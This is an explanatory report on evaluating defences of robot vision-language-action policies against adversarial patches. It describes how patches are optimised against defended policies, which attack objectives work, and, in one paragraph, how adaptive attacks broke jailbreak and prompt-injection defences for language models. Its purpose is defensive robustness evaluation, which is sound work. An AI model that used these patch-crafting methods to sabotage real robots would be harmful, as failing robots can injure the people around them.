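# Adaptive attack evaluation of defences against adversarial patches on robot policies

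## Robot policies, adversarial patches and the defences against them

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image that has been optimised to make a machine-learning model go wrong. An attacker can print a patch and leave it on a table or a wall, whereas pixel-level attacks spread faint noise over the whole image and so require tampering with the camera feed. The earliest work that *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites for the idea is *Adversarial Patch* (Tom Brown and colleagues, 2017). Image classifiers and object detectors were the usual targets for years afterwards.

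The patches target a robot policy, a learned function from camera images, an instruction and joint readings to robot actions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made patches that cut one policy's success rate to zero in simulation, and defences followed. A defence can look strong if it is tested only with patches made to defeat the undefended policy, because those may fail even when a patch made with the defence in mind would work. In an adaptive attack evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and re-optimises the patch against the complete defended system.

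### From camera image to robot action

Most patch attacks on robots target vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Its visual encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into tiles and turns each tile into a vector. A small projector maps these vectors into the space that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors together with the instruction and outputs an action.

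An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Language models output tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and assigned each bin a token. At each step the model outputs seven tokens, and software converts them back into a motion. Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so a patch that only shifts the model's choice to the next bin produces a wrong token but barely changes the movement.

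OpenVLA takes a single image and no joint readings at all. The policy that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, introduced is closer to the general definition: it takes two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles. It also has no action tokens. Its output is a chunk of 50 future actions, as continuous numbers, and it produces them by flow matching. In training, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε,

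A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration), and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise towards the demonstration. In use, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of the form

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o),

where o is the current observation and v is the direction the network computes. An attacker who wants to corrupt this output has no bin to flip. The patch has to bend the path from noise to action, and it has to do so for whatever noise the policy happens to draw.

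*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines the two designs in OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps OpenVLA's backbone but replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous actions.

### Why small errors grow

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and each action in it changes the next camera image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy trained by imitation learns from situations the human demonstrator encountered. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrator seldom encountered, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to make another mistake.

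Suppose a task takes H steps and the policy has a small probability p of making a mistake at each. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is pH. If the robot can never recover, one mistake can spoil every remaining step, up to H of them, and the expected loss can grow like pH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation algorithm avoids this quadratic growth in the worst case. The loss is often smaller in real tasks, because a robot that fumbles a grasp can sometimes try again.

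On its 20 Hz arms, π0 executes a chunk of 16 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds, before it processes another image. It therefore makes 25 decisions in a 20-second task, whereas a policy that picks one action at a time at 5 Hz makes 100. Making fewer decisions gives π0 fewer chances to err, but Zeng and colleagues stress that it cannot correct a bad chunk until the robot has carried it out.

A policy's ordinary mistakes are occasional, but a patch that stays in view appears in every image the policy receives and affects every decision, including those that might have let the robot recover. The error on a single image is therefore a poor guide to the patch's effect on a whole task. A small error can ruin a rollout if it is repeated at each step, and a large one can leave the outcome unchanged if the robot has time to recover.

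### The patch equation

Write x for the clean camera image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The patched image is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ.

Here δ is the patch, padded out to the size of the image, and m is a mask of the same size that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the pixels of x that it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker optimises δ. The mask m marks where the patch appears in each frame, so it can change as the camera moves.

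A common patch size in this literature is 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, which is 4.98% of the area. With three colour channels, the attacker sets 7,500 of the image's 150,528 values. Wang and colleagues tried patches covering 3% to 10% of the image, or squares of roughly 39 to 71 pixels a side.

OpenVLA's encoder divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of tiles, and a patch covering five per cent of the image touches between 16 and 25 of the 256. The other tiles enter the network intact, but the network mixes information between tiles at every layer. Xu and colleagues examined the attention weights, which govern this mixing, for OpenVLA's instruction tokens. A random-noise patch left the pattern of weights largely stable, but an optimised patch shifted weight from the robot arm and the objects onto the patch from the first layer on.

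### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing the limits on the attacker. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) limits the patch's size by including an area budget in the optimisation problem. The allowed placement matters too, because a patch that covers the cup the robot is meant to pick up causes failure by hiding the cup, as a blank piece of card would.

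Attacks also differ in the number of patches they use. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) allows one localised patch and rules out any change to the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. Patches are harder to count when a robot has several cameras. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use a wrist camera as well as a fixed one, and the wrist view shifts as the arm moves. Xu and colleagues could not align the two views of one patch in real time, so they applied a separate patch to each camera. This attacker effectively has two patches, and neither has to look right from the other camera's position. A single printed sheet is a weaker attack in that respect, and a sheet that only the fixed camera can see is weaker still.

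What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker can place. Four levels of access recur.

An attacker with access only to a public parent model, such as OpenVLA, optimises a patch on it and hopes that the patch transfers to a private policy fine-tuned from that model or a related one. Lu and colleagues, who assume access only to gradients from one stand-in model, found that a single linear map from that model's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variance in a target model's features. This makes transfer more plausible, since a patch that shifts one model's features tends to cause a corresponding shift in the other's.

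An attacker with access to the deployed policy's outputs but not its gradients submits images and instructions, records the actions the policy returns, and adjusts the patch by trial and error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* includes an attacker of this type.

An attacker with full access to the undefended policy has its parameters and can compute exact gradients, which show how to change each pixel of the patch. Wang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA with this level of access. If the attacker optimises the patch only against the undefended policy, evaluators then replay that fixed patch against the defended policy.

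Full access to the defended policy also includes the defence's code, parameters, alarm threshold and the distribution of any random choices it makes, but not the values it will draw at run time. Evaluators who built the defence already have all of this, so they need no further access to test it in this strictest setting.

These four cannot be strictly ranked. Queries to a deployed system pass through any defence running on it, so an attacker who sees only outputs can learn things about the defence that complete knowledge of the undefended policy would not reveal. Attackers can also be limited by time. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers an attacker who must design the patch from only the first few frames of a run.

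### Four families of defence

Robust fine-tuning changes the policy's parameters so that patches disturb it less. In the version of Xu and colleagues, only the visual encoder E changes, starting from a copy of the original encoder E₀, and training minimises

α‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(x') − E₀(x)‖²,

with α = 0.5. The left-hand term keeps the features of clean images where they were, so that the language model behind the encoder still works without retraining. The right-hand term pulls the features of a patched image back to those of the clean one. The patch is under optimisation all the while, training uses every intermediate version of it, and the procedure restarts it from random values every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder does not merely memorise one pattern. Nothing extra runs on the robot afterwards. The open question with any such training is how far it carries over to patches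 unlike those the encoder met.

Purification finds suspicious regions of the image and removes, blurs or repaints them before the policy acts, without changing the policy itself. The idea comes from image classification, where *Jedi* locates patches by their entropy (roughly, how irregular the pixel values are) and *PatchZero* sets the pixels it has flagged to zero. JPEG compression and Gaussian blur are cruder methods that process the whole frame without looking for a patch. *RECLAIM* (2026), a patch defence for VLAs that uses attention feedback, cites two more purification methods from computer vision, PAD and DIFFender. Purification can fail by missing the patch or by erasing something the robot needs.

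A detector computes a score for each observation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, after which the robot might stop or call for help. Choosing the threshold is difficult for robots because false alarms accumulate over a rollout. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per image, a rollout with 100 images would contain at least one false alarm 63% of the time if the images were independent (successive frames are not, so the real figure would differ). *Detect and Suppress* (2026) instead pairs detection with a correction to the policy's internal representations, leaving the input image and the policy's parameters unchanged.

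Certification provides a proof that covers every patch within stated limits. One method uses 25 square masks, each 84 pixels wide and placed at 35-pixel intervals, so that at least one mask completely hides a 50 × 50 patch anywhere in a 224 × 224 image. The model runs once under each mask. If all 25 outputs agree, they match the output from the run in which the patch was hidden, which the attacker could not influence. For a classifier, agreement means the same label. Two continuous robot actions are hardly ever identical, so a certificate for a policy must define how close actions need to be to count as agreeing. Even then, a guarantee about one action does not guarantee the outcome of the task. *CertVLA* (2026) applies certified defence to VLAs.

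### LIBERO and the success rate

Nearly everyone in this field evaluates on the same simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, which is whether a robot can learn new tasks without losing old ones, and work on VLAs has since adopted it as a general test of manipulation. Papers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must choose between two identical bowls by their location and put the correct one on a plate. In Object, it picks and places a different item in each task. Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what the robot should do with them. Long has longer tasks with several stages.

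The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether one object is in another or whether a drawer is open, and ends the rollout as a success when all of them hold. The success rate is the percentage of rollouts that succeed before time runs out. It does not measure how a rollout failed, so an arm that freezes scores the same zero as one that sweeps everything off the table.

The usual protocol is 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite. Wang et al. and Xu et al. publish failure rates, which this report converts to success rates from here on by subtracting them from 100. Without any patch, they found the following success rates (in per cent).

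| Policy, and who measured it | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Wang and colleagues | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 |
| OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues | 85.9 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Xu and colleagues | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| π0, Xu and colleagues | 96.5 | 97.7 | 88.0 | 59.2 |

Success rates under attack have to be reported alongside clean success rates. OpenVLA fails nearly half the time on Long even without an attack, so a 50% success rate there under attack would be an excellent result for OpenVLA but a very poor one for OpenVLA-OFT, which has a much higher clean rate.

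A patch of random noise also lowers the robot's success rate, even though nobody optimised it. Averaged over the suites, noise reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 71.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests and from 74.7% to 53.3% in Xu and colleagues' tests. Placement is a plausible cause of this large difference. Wang and colleagues picked spots that hid neither the objects nor the robot, while Xu and colleagues concede that a patch may occasionally cover something important.

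With these pieces in place, the question of adaptive evaluation is short. Fix the defended policy and the attacker's limits, and let the attacker know the defence. How low can the success rate go? In symbols, the quantity of interest is

min over permitted δ of P(success | defended policy, δ).

No experiment measures this minimum directly. If an evaluator searches for patches and finds one that leaves the robot succeeding 60% of the time, the minimum is 60% or lower, sampling error aside. How much lower depends on how good the search was.

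## Re-optimising the patch against the defended policy

Let S(δ) be the defended policy's probability of success with patch δ in view, and let S* be the minimum of S(δ) over all permitted patches. A robustness claim is a claim about S*. Testing any number of patches gives only an upper bound on S*. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted patch.

A fixed patch can give a very loose upper bound on S*, the defended policy's success rate under the strongest patch, because the search that produced the fixed patch did not account for the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the undefended policy succeeds 2% of the time under patch A and 10% under patch B, so the attacker keeps A. A defence then raises the success rate to 90% under A but only to 12% under B. An evaluator who replays A will report 90%, which is a valid upper bound but at least 78 points above S*, since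 patch B holds success to 12%.

Real robot policies show a milder version of this. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's visual encoder against their own attack, EDPA, and then tested the result with several kinds of patch. On the Spatial suite, the success rate was 60.6% under an EDPA patch and 34.6% under a patch made with an older method by Wang, Han and colleagues. Both figures are upper bounds on the defended policy's worst-case success rate, so only the lower one matters for judging the defence.

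For image classifiers, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, write the corresponding quantity as

E_x min over p, l of 1[f(A(x, p, l)) = y],

where A pastes patch p onto image x at location l, and the bracket counts 1 if the classifier f still outputs the correct label y. They warn that a gradient search gives only an upper bound on this and that the bound "could be very loose". Their minimum sits inside the average, which means the attacker may design a new patch for every image. Nobody can redesign a printed sheet between one camera frame and the next, so for a robot the minimum belongs outside the average over frames. This makes a difference to the number, since an average of minima is never higher than the minimum of the averages. A similar choice arises over tasks. An attacker who knows which task the robot will do can bring the patch that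 works best for that task, and an evaluator who wants to cover this attacker should take the lowest success rate for each task and then average over tasks.

### The record of broken defences

Image classification has the longest record of re-attacks on published defences, which helps show how loose such bounds are in practice. Most of this record concerns faint noise spread over the whole image, but the argument about upper bounds is the same.

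Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that images that fooled the classifier still existed but following the gradient no longer led to them. Processing steps without a derivative, random choices at run time and very deep chains of computation can all cause this. Athalye and colleagues worked around each cause and cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other.

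One of these defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it with a small set of fixed resizings, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, but dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence re-encoded the pixel values and also used adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images). Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the re-attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves on its own.

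Adaptive attacks do not always refute the claims made for a defence. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the re-attack did not refute their designers' claims, although those claims were modest (the measured accuracies were 47% and 15%).

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, whereas almost none had in 2017, but the published figures could still be unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences using existing techniques, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, deliberately ruins the gradient by having each layer of the network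 pass on only its k largest values. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%.

Chiang and colleagues did the same for patches. They tested two defences that clean the image before classification. Local gradient smoothing dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and digital watermarking masks areas to which the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive. They ran a standard gradient attack on each defence twice, once ignoring the cleaning step and once including it in the optimisation. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for three patch sizes in pixels.

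| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing, attack ignores it | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient smoothing, attack includes it | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Watermarking, attack ignores it | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Watermarking, attack includes it | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The smallest patch covers about 2% of the image, and this attacker could place patches only in the corners. Even so, including the defence in the optimisation lowered gradient smoothing's score by 64 to 70 points. These experiments come closer than the others to the case of a robot with a purification defence, because the attack, patch size and classifier stay the same within each pair of rows, and the only change is whether the attack takes the defence into account.

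Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences make the user's request stand out from the untrusted text around it. Against these two, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Gradient methods still work badly on text because it is discrete, so Nasr and colleagues relied more on search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Pixels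 vary continuously, so a patch attacker can usually make better use of gradients.

High accuracy against an attack that ignores the defence is weak evidence of robustness, because defences with such results have repeatedly fallen to near-zero accuracy once the attack took them into account. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but this doesn't give the probability that the next defence will fail. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas rather than a random sample, and none of those defences protected a robot.

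### The re-optimisation loop

The evaluator first freezes the defended policy's parameters, alarm thresholds and all other settings. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified, and any later change to the defence calls for a new attack. They liken the final adaptive attack to a test set in machine learning. If a designer sees the patch, adjusts a threshold and reports how the new version performs against the same patch, those results come from a fixed-patch test.

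With the system frozen, each step of the loop draws a batch of camera images and their instructions, typically from recorded demonstrations. Xu and colleagues use 16 images per step for 50,000 steps, a total of 800,000 images counting repeats, and the patch has to work across all of them. Demonstrations seldom include the situations a robot drifts into under attack, so an evaluator can add frames from rollouts in which an earlier version of the patch was visible.

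The loop then pastes the current patch into each image, only where the attacker's limits allow.

What makes the attack adaptive comes next: each patched image goes through the whole defence, in the order in which the robot would run it. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the complete defence, or a function very close to it, and including any pre-processing if at all possible. It is easy to leave part of the defence out by accident. EDPA computes its loss from the visual encoder's output, so it fully covers a defence that consists of a retrained encoder. If the defence instead smoothed the final actions, EDPA would run without complaint and ignore it, because nothing after the encoder affects the number that EDPA maximises. (Some cleaning steps have no usable gradient, and attackers have substitutes for those.)

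From the defended output, the loop computes a loss L that should rise as the robot's behaviour gets worse. In EDPA's case the loss measures how far the patch shifts the image features. The loop averages the loss over the batch and updates the patch. A common rule is projected gradient descent, here in the form that climbs,

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, η is the step size, and clip returns any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it. With Xu and colleagues' step size of 2/255, this rule can take a pixel from black to white in 128 steps. An attacker without access to this gradient, such as the black-box attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, could estimate it from how the actions change when the patch changes slightly.

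Each run of the optimisation loop takes thousands of updates and produces one candidate patch. The evaluator repeats the run from different random pixel values to get more candidates. It is better to test every candidate on scenes not used in the optimisation and keep the one that gives the lowest task success rate for the policy. Loss on the training images is a poor basis for choosing, because a patch can overfit those images and a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer completed tasks.

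The evaluator then has to measure the chosen patch again in fresh rollouts. If ten candidates each leave a true success rate of 50% and each is measured over 50 rollouts, the lowest measured rate averages about 39% by chance alone. Reporting that figure would make the defence look 11 points worse than it is against that patch. Even with 500 rollouts per candidate, the lowest rate would average about 47%. A rate that came out low by luck is no longer a valid upper bound on S*, so skipping this measurement makes the defence look worse than it is, whereas most of the other shortcuts make it look better.

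### How long to search, and from where

Almost any defence can look strong if the evaluator searches badly for attacks. The original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and never repeated them. Tramèr and colleagues say that repetitions alone can often reduce accuracy by ten points or more. When they raised the number of steps to 400, the loss fluctuated and the attack still succeeded mostly by chance. The attack that worked took only 100 steps, but at each step it averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image.

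That comes to two million gradient evaluations for one small image. Xu and colleagues' settings come to 800,000 for a patch that has to work on an entire task suite. The comparison is rough, since one evaluation of a VLA's encoder takes far more compute than one of a small classifier, but it suggests that 50,000 steps is not excessive against a defence that makes the gradient hard to use.

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attack to fewer than several thousand iterations, because making the attacker wait ten seconds instead of one does not make a system more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise do not consider a defence secure if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day. An attacker needs to make a patch only once and can then print it as often as required, so a day of computing seems a small obstacle. Evaluators can check whether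 they gave the attack enough computing by saving the patch at intervals and plotting the policy's success rate under each saved patch against the number of optimisation steps. If the success rate is still falling at the end, the attack stopped because its budget ran out, and the defence's limit is somewhere below the measured rate.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a failed search when attacking classifiers: an attack without gradients beats one that has them, a single large step beats many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the gradient search misses, or allowing a larger disturbance doesn't make the attack more successful. The same signs apply to patches, which also allow another check. A patch that may fill the whole camera image can always imitate a blank frame, so if the robot does better with an optimised patch of this kind than with a blank frame,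 the optimiser isn't working.

An evaluator can save time by starting the search from the fixed patch, which already defeats the undefended policy and may need only small changes. If the fixed patch also stays among the candidates, the selected patch will be at least as strong, apart from sampling error. But the fixed patch can be a bad starting point when the defence is robust fine-tuning, because that training has flattened the policy's response to patches of this kind, and the gradient there may be small or may not point towards a stronger patch. Random starts avoid this problem. It makes sense to run both kinds of start and keep whichever patch leaves the policy with the lower success rate on the held-out scenes.

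### Fixed and re-optimised patches on the same robot policies

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, compare the two kinds of patch directly on several defended versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Their own defence reuses robust fine-tuning, because fine-tuning a visual encoder against EDPA patches takes considerable resources and would normally have to be repeated for each new task. They fine-tuned the encoders of the Spatial and Object policies and recorded the changes in each encoder's parameters. They then added a combination of the two changes to the encoders of the Goal and Long policies, with no adversarial training on Goal or Long.

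The obvious combination is the mean of the two changes, Δ̄. But the changes point in nearly unrelated directions (their cosine similarity is 0.09), so much of each is lost in the averaging and the mean is short. The method, SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the mean and restores the length:

Δ_SN = r · Δ̄ / ‖Δ̄‖,

where r is the average length of the two original changes. Here this amounts to multiplying the mean by about 1.35.

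For the fixed test, Zhang and colleagues optimised EDPA patches against each undefended policy and replayed them on the defended versions. They noted that the gains could partly reflect a mismatch between the policy under test and the one the patch was optimised against, so they ran EDPA again for 50,000 steps against each version separately. Each condition had 500 rollouts, with one patch in the main camera's view and another in the wrist camera's. The table gives success rates in per cent.

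| Policy version | Goal, clean | Goal, fixed patch | Goal, re-optimised | Long, clean | Long, fixed patch | Long, re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Change from Spatial alone | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Mean of both changes | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| SN-TRV | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
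| Adversarial fine-tuning on the suite itself | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

The undefended rows don't change because the fixed patch already came from an attack on that policy. Every defended version does worse against the re-optimised patches than against the fixed one, by 10.8 to 15.2 points on Goal and 32.8 to 41.4 points on Long. All the drops are well beyond sampling error.

On Long, the attack lowers the undefended policy's success rate by 83.2 points, from 93.2% to 10.0%. Adversarial fine-tuning recovers 75.2 of those points (90%) against the fixed patch, but only 33.8 (41%) against the re-optimised patch. On Goal, the corresponding recoveries are 99% and 84%. Testing with only the fixed patch therefore overstates the defence on both Goal and Long. Fine-tuning still works well on Goal, but on Long it is a partial defence that the fixed patch made look nearly complete.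 These experiments do not establish why the difference is so much larger on Long, but it may be because Long's tasks have several stages, which gives the patch more opportunities to make a rollout fail.

The fixed patch is only partly reliable for ranking defences. SN-TRV's lead over the plain mean is about the same under both tests (18.8 and 19.8 points on Goal, 17.4 and 18.0 on Long), but the top two defences on Long change places. Adversarial fine-tuning leads SN-TRV by 5.8 points against the fixed patch and trails it by 2.8 against the re-optimised ones.

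The 2.8 points correspond to 14 rollouts out of 500. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.466 × 0.534/500 + 0.438 × 0.562/500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points, which is more than the difference itself. A 95% interval runs from about 3 points in favour of adversarial fine-tuning to 9 in favour of SN-TRV. Zhang and colleagues are right not to claim that their method is generally superior on this evidence. The 5.8-point lead under the fixed patch, on the other hand, is 2.4 times its standard error. Someone who read only the fixed-patch column would have fair grounds for preferring adversarial fine-tuning on Long, and the re-optimised column removes those grounds without supplying any for the opposite choice. On Goal fine-tuning keeps a lead of 4.2 points after re-optimisation, with a standard error of 2.4, so that comparison is inconclusive too.

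These standard errors reflect only the variation between rollouts, not between patch searches. Another random start could have produced a stronger patch against either policy. If restarts matter as much here as Tramèr and colleagues found for classifiers, the choice of start could easily account for more than 2.8 points. Optimising several patches per policy, each from a different random start, would measure this variation.

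Stronger attacks may also exist within the same limits. Zhang and colleagues optimised the main-camera patch and the wrist-camera patch independently and combined them only for the test. A joint search could choose that same pair, so the best jointly optimised pair is at least as strong as the one they tested. The undefended policy's results suggest that the two views interact. On Long, the main-camera patch alone leaves 68.4% success and the wrist patch alone leaves 48.2%. If each patch independently preserved its own fraction of the clean successes, both together would leave about 35%, but the actual figure is 10.0%. Joint optimisation might well exploit this interaction further.

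The attacks also used EDPA's objective throughout. A patch made with a different objective left the original OpenVLA with 2.8% success on Goal, even after adversarial fine-tuning. The re-optimised figures are therefore still upper bounds on robustness, though much better ones than the fixed-patch figures.

Zhang and colleagues re-optimised the patches only in these simulated OpenVLA-OFT tests. In their other experiments, they optimised the patches against the original policies. Those experiments include the trials on a physical arm, where SN-TRV raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, and the simulations with π0, where it raised success on Long from 32.8% to 71.4%. The OpenVLA-OFT results on Long suggest that a re-optimised patch could reduce π0's success well below 71.4%.

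### Whether the attacker would know the defence

One objection is that this procedure assumes the attacker knows far too much. Someone who leaves a printed patch on a workbench will seldom have the robot's parameters, and is even less likely to have the defence's. On this view, a fixed patch is the realistic test, and re-optimisation measures a threat that hardly anyone faces.

Some evidence supports the objection. Tramèr and colleagues call transferred attacks weak in practice. They note that two networks with the same architecture can have quite different internal features if they start training from different random values, and that the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Xu and colleagues criticised the earlier patches of Wang, Han and colleagues for requiring the entire policy's parameters, and designed EDPA to need only the encoder's. A defence that fails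 against a fully informed attacker may still stop a less informed one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats this as an open question for image classifiers and sets out to measure how nine defences perform as an adaptive attacker without access to the parameters grows stronger.

The objection is weaker for robot policies than for classifiers trained from scratch, because so many robot policies are derived from a few public models. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, made seven kinds of patch for OpenVLA using only the Spatial suite and tested them on all four suites. OpenVLA's success rate was at most 10% on every suite, including the three not used to make the patches. Lu and colleagues optimised a patch on the original OpenVLA and tested it on a variant of OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate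 fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. Patches made with older objectives left the same policy with a success rate between 41% and 69%, so a good attack can transfer, but transfer isn't guaranteed.

Those results concern undefended policies, and they show that keeping the policy private gives little protection. Keeping the defence secret is hard too. Researchers publish their defences, often with code, as Xu and colleagues did. A company that sells robots gives the defence to every customer, and queries to the robot also reveal something about it. Once the details leak, the company can't make them secret again. Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have followed a rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows its design. Nasr and colleagues apply it to machine learning because, if the attacker knows the design and has ample computing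 power, the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of the attacker. Athalye and colleagues ask for slightly less, holding that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training procedure and submit queries.

An attacker with full access to the defended policy can do anything a less informed attacker can, including replay a fixed patch. So if S* is high for the fully informed attacker, it is at least as high for all others within the same limits on the patch. A high success rate against a fixed patch, however, does not imply a high success rate against a better-informed attacker. The fixed-patch figure can still be published as the success rate against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and users who face only such attackers may care about it more. But calling it robustness without that qualification is misleading.

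Zhang and colleagues did not test a plausible attacker who knows the fine-tuning recipe but lacks the defended policy's parameters. This attacker, who has more knowledge than one unaware of the defence but less than one with full access, may be the most relevant for robust fine-tuning. They could download the public policy, run the published fine-tuning themselves, and optimise the patch against their own copy. How well the patch would transfer to the real defended policy would have to be tested, since two runs of the same training can produce different parameters. With SN-TRV, the attacker might not even need to repeat the training. The method lets developers add one stored change to many policies, so anyone who obtains that change can add it to a public encoder from the same family and get an encoder close to the defended one.

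## Choosing an attack objective that fits the policy and the defence

The re-optimisation loop follows the gradient of a loss because the success rate has no usable gradient. A rollout ends in success or failure after many actions in a simulator that usually isn't differentiable, and measuring the success rate under even one patch takes hundreds of rollouts. The evaluator therefore needs a substitute loss that can be computed from a single camera image, such as the error in the next action, but there is no guarantee that a patch that raises this loss will also make the robot fail.

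A poorly chosen attack objective can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the evaluator re-optimises the patch. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA against EDPA, and the resulting policy succeeds 34.2% of the time under an EDPA patch, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence with a patch made for a different objective, AGSD, and found a success rate of 3.4%. An evaluator who ran only EDPA could easily miss this weakness, however many steps and restarts they allowed.

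A matched objective fits the policy's action output, the defence's mechanism and the harm being measured. A loss on action tokens doesn't fit a policy that has none. A loss on image features is a poor fit for a defence trained to hold those features steady, because a patch might still change the actions by another route. A loss that makes the wrist rotate wrongly is a poor fit for measuring task success if the task doesn't depend on that rotation. Reading the policy's code is enough to check that the loss fits the action output, but checking the other two usually requires experiments.

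### Losses on the action

For each of the seven numbers in an action, OpenVLA computes a probability p_b for every bin b from 1 to 256. The standard attack on a classifier raises the cross-entropy, −log p_correct, by making the correct bin less probable. This loss is the same whether the probability moves to the next bin, which barely changes the movement, or to the far end of the range.

Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy as a baseline and proposed the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), which takes the size of the error into account. It computes a probability-weighted average of the bins,

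s = Σ_b p_b · b/256,

and the attacker minimises

L_UADA = Σ (s − a)²,

summed over the action numbers under attack, where a is the end of the range farther from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then a = 1, and minimising the loss pushes the action towards the largest possible error.

Averaging over the bins makes the loss smooth, but the robot executes only the most probable bin. Suppose the correct bin, at 0.3, keeps a probability of 0.4 and the remaining 0.6 is spread thinly over the bins between 0.9 and 1. The average s rises to about 0.69, which looks like a large error, but the robot still makes the correct movement. An evaluator should therefore check the executed actions as well as the loss.

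Wang and colleagues compared objectives by normalised action discrepancy, the action error as a percentage of the largest possible error. When they attacked only the gripper's movement along the x-axis, using simulation data, UADA reached 21.0% and cross-entropy 14.1%. Both patches left an average success rate of 0.2%, so the undefended policy's success rate did not distinguish the two objectives. The success rates differed in a harder test, in which they made the patches from recordings of a real robot and the original OpenVLA, then transferred them to the LIBERO versions. UADA left 3.2% success and cross-entropy 26.2%.

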